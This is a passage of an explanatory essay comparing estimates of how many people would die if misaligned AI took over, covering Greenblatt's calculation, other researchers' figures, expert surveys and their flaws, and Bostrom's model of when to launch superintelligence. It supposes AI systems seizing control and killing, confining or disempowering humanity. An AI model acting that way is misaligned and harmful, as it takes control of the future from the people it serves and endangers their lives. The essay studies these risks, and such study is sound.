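Greenblatt gives no separate figure for captivity. By his definition of a takeover, the survivors have effectively no power, so the half of humanity he expects to live could include people confined to shelters, people living freely on an Earth they no longer control, and people who had agreed to become uploads. It could also include people in a condition as bad as death, which he considers possible but doesn't count.

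### If AI systems probably wouldn't care

One commenter on the Redwood Research notes finds the reasoning sensible but puts the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. The commenter assigns about 1% to concern that survives from training, 1% to acausal trade with humans elsewhere, and 5–10% to trade with aliens.

The table shows the results of replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12.5%, the middle of that range, while keeping his other numbers the same. It also includes the 50% that Paul Christiano could accept. It uses Greenblatt's assumption that everyone dies if AI systems expand their industry with no motive to spare people.

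| Chance of any motive to spare people | Extinction | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 51% | 68% |
| 12.5% (the commenter) | 81% | 88% |

The extinction figure depends heavily on that assumption. In Greenblatt's estimates, 60% of the industrial expansions that kill a large share of people kill everyone. If the same were true with the commenter's 12.5%, the chance of extinction would be 53%, and 81% of people would be expected to die. The commenter should expect most people to die either way, but it is much less clear whether humanity would survive.

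The other inputs affect Greenblatt's total less. Doubling the chance that the takeover itself causes extinction, from 5% to 10%, adds only about four percentage points. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI systems would have any reason to keep people alive.

Greenblatt doesn't think this disagreement should affect what people do. Whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, people would lose control of their future, and he thinks that future would probably be much less good.

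### Other estimates that assume a takeover

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. This differs from Greenblatt's 50% because "billions" could mean anything from two billion people, a quarter of humanity, to everyone. Even if the other takeovers killed nobody, Christiano's figure could mean expected deaths of about 12% to 50% of humanity.

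Greenblatt's estimate has changed. In the same discussion, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and thought two thirds of those cases would be extinctions, which made extinction about 33% likely. He later lowered the 50% to 20%, and gave a 40% chance that more than half of people would die. If two thirds of the cases with more than 99% dead were still extinctions, the chance of extinction would have been about 13%. His 25% in the 2025 notes is between 13% and 33%.

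Nate Soares gives no probability. In the discussion of his essay, he says he isn't confident that people would get no future at all, since they might have a small one on an asteroid turned into a computer, or in an alien zoo. But he thinks every plausible future for humanity after such a takeover involves something he would call death. He also thinks AI systems are unlikely to leave people alive but confined to the solar system. He and Greenblatt disagree partly about what counts as survival, since Soares excludes an improved imitation of humanity.

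Another critic of Greenblatt expects about 89% of people to die in a takeover. This critic's full forecast, which doesn't assume a takeover, has three parts:

- a 29% chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny fraction survive, in zoo-like captivity;
- an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people; and
- a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

The 89% makes sense if nearly all takeovers fall into the first two groups and about half of people die in the second, because (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 0.89. On this view, takeovers that spare almost everyone are very rare.

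The critic argues that outcomes in the middle are unlikely because people would fight back. If they saw the oceans about to boil, they would either stop the AI system or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals and armies can also keep deaths low, but once they are overwhelmed, deaths rise suddenly. The critic compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

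The point about hospitals and armies is good, but the comparison with airliners is weak because people are scattered across a planet, not together in one aircraft. Even the Black Death left perhaps half to two-thirds of Europe's population alive. A takeover might also leave people no means of fighting back, and a system that assessed itself as secure would have less reason to exterminate them.

### Estimates that do not assume a takeover

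Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares are best known for claiming that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. According to Bostrom, they regard this outcome as almost certain. To agree with them, someone has to believe both that a superintelligence would almost certainly take over and that people would almost certainly die afterwards. Greenblatt's notes address only the second belief.

Multiplying an estimate that assumes a takeover by the chance of a takeover gives the overall risk from one. Someone who thinks a takeover is 20% likely and accepts Greenblatt's figures would put the chance of extinction from a takeover at 5%, and the chance that any given person dies because of one at 10%.

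Most estimates in the news are of "p(doom)", the overall probability of an AI catastrophe, rather than the probability given a takeover. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put his at 10–20% and Elon Musk at about 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has estimated a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun gives no number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. All of them except Yampolskiy could accept Greenblatt's 25% and still disagree about how likely a takeover is.

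Surveys cover more people, though their questions are rarely the same. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a survey by the research group AI Impacts of people who had published at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, estimated risks to humanity. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible, *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers what they meant by "doom".

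| Who answered | When | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,778 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Autumn 2023 | Will AI cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Half said at least 5% |
| 169 experts and superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2022 | Will AI cause extinction by 2100? | Median of 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for superforecasters |
| 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Will humanity die out or permanently lose power before 2100? | Median of 25% |
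| 21 readers of the Effective Altruism Forum | December 2025 | Does disempowerment count as doom? | About 80% said no |

Only the forecasting tournament's question separates extinction from disempowerment. The AI Impacts researchers might have assigned much of their 5% to a future in which people lived comfortably but had no power. The readers' poll suggests that this distinction matters, because most respondents wouldn't have called such a future doom. One of them, in the comments on *Quick polls on AGI doom*, thought disempowerment 60% likely but catastrophe much less likely.

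### Why these numbers are weak evidence

The wording of the question affects the answer. In AI Impacts' survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would outperform humans at every task.

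Researchers seem far less worried about extinction when nobody suggests it to them. In the survey behind Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% raised existential risk, compared with 11% who raised malicious use and 9% who raised misinformation. The other 97% might still give extinction some probability if asked. A larger group in the same survey worried about controlling advanced AI.

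The people who answer may not be typical either. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and those who worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. People who attend a meeting about AI safety have usually already decided that the danger is serious. The readers' poll had only 21 respondents. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share who don't count disempowerment as doom could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. One commenter also found many of the poll's questions confused.

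Some survey respondents may give a more respectable number than the one they believe. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a researcher remembers feeling uneasy about an anonymous survey in 2020. The researcher wanted to give 65% to outcomes that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%, and worried about making the community look weird, but answered honestly.

The biggest problem with these estimates is that there have been no past takeovers to check them against. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just giving you their gut feeling". Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually had an answer within a year or so, and that skill may not carry over to a new kind of event decades ahead. In the tournament, they and the AI experts argued for months without moving much closer together. Both groups also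 expected AI to reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2030 or later, but it did so in 2025. That is a reason not to trust their numbers too much, though it doesn't mean they underestimated the danger.

Greenblatt states the guesses behind the calculation more openly, but they are still guesses. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows which ones matter. A survey that asks only for a final number can't show whether two people who both say 10% agree about anything else.

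### The risk compared with ordinary mortality

About 0.8% of people die each year from all causes. Someone who thinks a takeover is 20% likely and accepts Greenblatt's figures would put their chance of dying because of a takeover at 10%. The average person has about the same chance of dying from ordinary causes over 14 years. A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly risk is 0.07%, would take about 150 years at that rate to reach 10%. Older people therefore have less to lose from AI, and more to gain if a superintelligence could cure ageing.

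Bostrom turns this comparison into a model of when to launch a superintelligence. His simplest version, in which the only choice is between launching now and never, favours launching at any risk of extinction below 97%. In his next version, safety research reduces the risk over time, but people keep dying while everyone waits. The delay that gives people alive today the most years of life is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

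Here p is the risk today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. People's yearly chance of dying is m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ after it. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. The table shows some of his results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
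| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it started. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and most of them would have survived the launch. Further delay would therefore not add years of life.

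Long delays make sense in this model only when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. Valuing distant years less favours a longer wait. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, valuing each year 3% less than the one before moves the best launch time from now to 29 years from now. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life today, it is again best to launch now.

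Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. Suppose that advanced AI is five years away, the risk is 50% today, and research reduces it by 5% a year until the system is ready. The best plan is to pause for about 16 months before deploying the system. He advises developing the system quickly and then taking some time to make it safe, but warns that a badly designed pause could drive development underground, strengthen military projects or turn into a permanent ban.

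In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Replying to other critics, Bostrom has said that he wouldn't argue that considering only people alive today is the correct approach. He sees it as one part of a fuller moral view.

The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, but today's actual rate is about 0.8%, because most deaths come later in life. Using this rate in the formula would mean waiting until the risk fell to about 6% instead of 19%. But 6% is too low, because the people alive today will become more likely to die as they age. A more realistic model would probably give a delay between the two.

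All these results assume that a failed launch kills everyone. Bostrom notes that many people might survive a misaligned superintelligence. In that case, the highest acceptable chance of building one could be above 97%, and plausibly 100%, depending on how long the survivors live.

Suppose half of people survive a takeover, as Greenblatt expects, and then live an ordinary 40 years each. Launching now is then better than never launching if the chance of a takeover is below 98.6%, which is hardly different from 97%. If a takeover were certain, launching would be better only if the survivors lived more than 80 years each on average. If 89% of people died, the survivors would need more than 360 years each, which they wouldn't get from an AI system that merely left them alone.

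Likewise, the prospect that AI systems would spare many people is a strong reason to launch sooner only if those systems would also greatly extend the survivors' lives. With a 50% chance of takeover that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years if a takeover kills everyone. If half of people survived, the best delay would fall to 2.8 years if they lived for another 1,400 years on average, but only to 9.2 years if they lived for an ordinary 40.

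Captivity would weaken that reason further. If survivors valued a year in captivity half as much as a year of ordinary life, they would each need 160 years instead of 80 for a certain takeover to be better than never launching. Bostrom's model gives every year of life a positive value, but someone who would rather die than live in captivity would have to give captive years a negative value, and extending them would make the outcome worse.
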